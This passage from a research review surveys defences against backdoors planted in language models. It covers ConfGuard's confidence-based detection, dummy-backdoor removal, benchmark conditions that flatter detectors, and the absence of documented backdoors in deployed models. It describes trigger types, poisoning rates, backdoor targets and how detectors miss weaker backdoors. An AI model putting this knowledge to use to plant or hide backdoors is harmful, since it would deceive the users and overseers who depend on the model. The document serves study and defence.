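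*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same trace while the model is answering. In ordinary text, the model's confidence regularly drops at points where several continuations are possible, but a memorised target has no such points. ConfGuard therefore stops the answer if the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99.

Their explanation is that the target appears in training far more often than anything else. With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the target appears 3,000 times and each ordinary example three times. This reasoning holds only if every poisoned example has the same output.

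Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, against a rare-word trigger, a grammatical one and three styles. The main target was one fixed computer command. These are the averages over the five triggers for Llama 3.1, with the share of attacks detected first and the share of false alarms second:

| Defence | SIQA | CommonsenseQA | UltraChat |
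|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 4% / 10% | 5% / 6% | 20% / 3% |
| CleanGen | 94% / 16% | 80% / 54% | 71% / 2% |
| ConfGuard | 99% / 2% | 97% / 8% | 99% / 5% |

SIQA and CommonsenseQA consist of multiple-choice questions, so the UltraChat conversations are the closest to open-ended generation. The detection rates count only cases in which the model wrote out the whole target.

Wang and colleagues attribute ONION's very poor results to the style and grammar triggers. That can't be the full explanation, because ONION also caught fewer than 4% of attacks with the rare-word trigger on SIQA and CommonsenseQA, though it caught 54% of attacks with that trigger on UltraChat.

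The comparison is a little unfair to CleanGen, which repairs answers and doesn't raise alarms. To use it as a detector, Wang and colleagues compared each repaired answer with the original and counted a large difference in meaning as an alarm. A false alarm in the table may therefore be a good answer whose content differs from the original. They also found CleanGen slower than its designers had, at 2.4 times the normal response time, while ConfGuard added less than half a per cent.

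ConfGuard's false alarms would be a bigger problem in real use than in the table, where half the test inputs contained the trigger. If one conversation in 1,000 contained it, then out of 100,000 conversations ConfGuard would catch about 99 of the 100 attacks but also stop about 5,300 ordinary answers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. With Qwen2.5 on CommonsenseQA, the false alarm rate was 19%. Wang and colleagues also limited answers to 50 tokens, and a longer ordinary answer is more likely to contain a run of predictable words.

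All the results for ConfGuard are for fixed targets. Wang and colleagues tried two targets besides the command, with similar success. They did not test slanted answers or a changed word in a translation, and neither would be expected to produce a long run of near-certain tokens.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

A defender may prefer to repair the model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) do this by planting a second backdoor, whose trigger the defender chooses. The defender trains the model to misbehave when that trigger appears, then trains it to behave properly despite the trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, disabling the second should also disable the original.

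To check this assumption, they measured how a trigger changes the model's internal vectors $h_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\Delta_\ell(\tau)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x\oplus\tau)-h_\ell(x)\big)$$

For two backdoors that both made the model comply with harmful requests, these average changes pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onward. Their cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. This may be because both backdoors lead to similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues still found similar changes on prompts where the two answers clearly differed, but only 4 of 99 prompts qualified.

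The removal itself worked well. The next table covers models that already had a backdoor when the defender received them. The trigger was always a rare word.

| Model and unknown trigger | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, random string | 84% | 1% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1, Shakespearean style | 93% | 7% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama 3.1, grammatical structure | 78% | 2% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
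| Mistral, random string | 78% | 0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral, Shakespearean style | 87% | 1% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral, grammatical structure | 55% | 0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective, leaving Llama 3.1's ASR at 58%, 88% and 24% for the same three triggers. A version of the method for developers who train the model themselves also reduced the ASR to 3% or less in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for the smaller models.

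Iwahana and colleagues write that the method largely preserves usefulness. That fits the results for Llama 3.1, but Mistral lost about half a point on MT-Bench each time. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a model that refused too readily would score very well. MT-Bench would reveal a model that refused everything, but perhaps not one that had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

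The method also worked against backdoors with two other aims. One backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with a fixed insult, and removal cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.5% or less. Another made models give wrong answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. With the unknown trigger present, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 2% to 70.5% after removal, close to its 72% without a trigger. Mistral's rose from 0.5% to 46%, but its accuracy on problems without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

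In each of these experiments, the planted backdoor had the same purpose as the unknown one. When Iwahana and colleagues instead planted the insult in models whose unknown backdoor produced harmful answers, the attack success rate fell only from 80% to 62% for Llama 3.1 and from 83% to 48% for Qwen2.5, and it did not fall for Mistral.

When a model generates text, the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. With a classifier, the defender can try each label in turn, as in trigger inversion, but Iwahana and colleagues describe the possible aims for free text as essentially unbounded. They suggest planting several backdoors with different aims and removing them together, but they haven't tested this.

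### Test conditions that flatter detectors

Even on classifiers, backdoor detectors can look better than they are. Yan and colleagues first tested three detectors on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment models, half of them with backdoors. The detectors caught 69 to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly labelled 83 to 100% of the others as clean.

They then trained their own backdoored RoBERTa models on film reviews and hate speech, varying how intensively each model learned from the poisoned data. Benchmark designers usually keep this intensity within a normal range. Above or below that range, the backdoors were harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, a detector went from finding every backdoored hate-speech model to finding none. Even with normal training, one detector missed almost all the backdoors in the film-review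 models, a failure that the benchmark's overall average had hidden.

Yan and colleagues tested only two-label classifiers, the easiest case for a method that searches label by label. TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020, provides similar evidence for language models. In its competitions, teams submitted detectors and NIST tested them on models the teams had not seen. The best trigger-inversion detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.94 on sentiment classifiers and 0.92 on question answering. In the 2024 round on language models, several scored a perfect 1.00.

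We can't conclude from that round that backdoors are easier to find in language models, because it only admitted backdoored models with an ASR above 95% for every trigger. The testers later ran the four best detectors on 12 models that had missed this standard. All four had scored perfectly on the official models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in a similar check on question answering most detectors lost less than 0.05. But the entry rule matters for free text, where attacks often fall short of 95%. Most of the slanted-answer backdoors in *BackdoorLLM*, for example, would not have qualified.

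This also helps explain why the programme's final report includes perfect scores on language models, while its summary warns that such models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores came from models with about 7 billion parameters and strong backdoors. In the examples that BAIT's designers describe, the trigger and target were both random sentences. The warning is about much larger models and subtler triggers, such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

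Reese and colleagues also report that detectors looking for statistical oddities in a model's parameters are fast but get worse as models grow. They found that detectors in general were fitted too closely to the conditions of each round, and were especially sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. The programme found no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean. It did little work on attacks against reasoning, and it did not cover models above 7 billion parameters or agents, which now do much of the work people give to language models.

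### Backdoors in deployed models

None of these studies documents a backdoor that an attacker planted in a language model in public use. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves or took models from earlier experiments. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's detection methods, applied to models from public repositories, had not revealed any coordinated attack on widely used systems.

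The real incidents they list are of other kinds. Attackers uploaded models to a public repository with malicious code in the files, which runs on the user's computer without a trigger. Others gradually changed what Gmail's spam filter treated as spam. An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. The closest case to a backdoored language model is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers published a tampered model under a name resembling that of a trusted one.

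Reese and colleagues warn against treating the lack of known cases as a guarantee of safety, and the test results support this warning. A clean scan is informative only if the detector would probably have found a backdoor. A detector that performs near random guessing, as with some of the weaker backdoors in TrojAI's models, passes backdoored models about as often as clean ones, so its results are almost uninformative. Scans of public repositories also leave out the commercial models that most people use, because outsiders can't examine their parameters.
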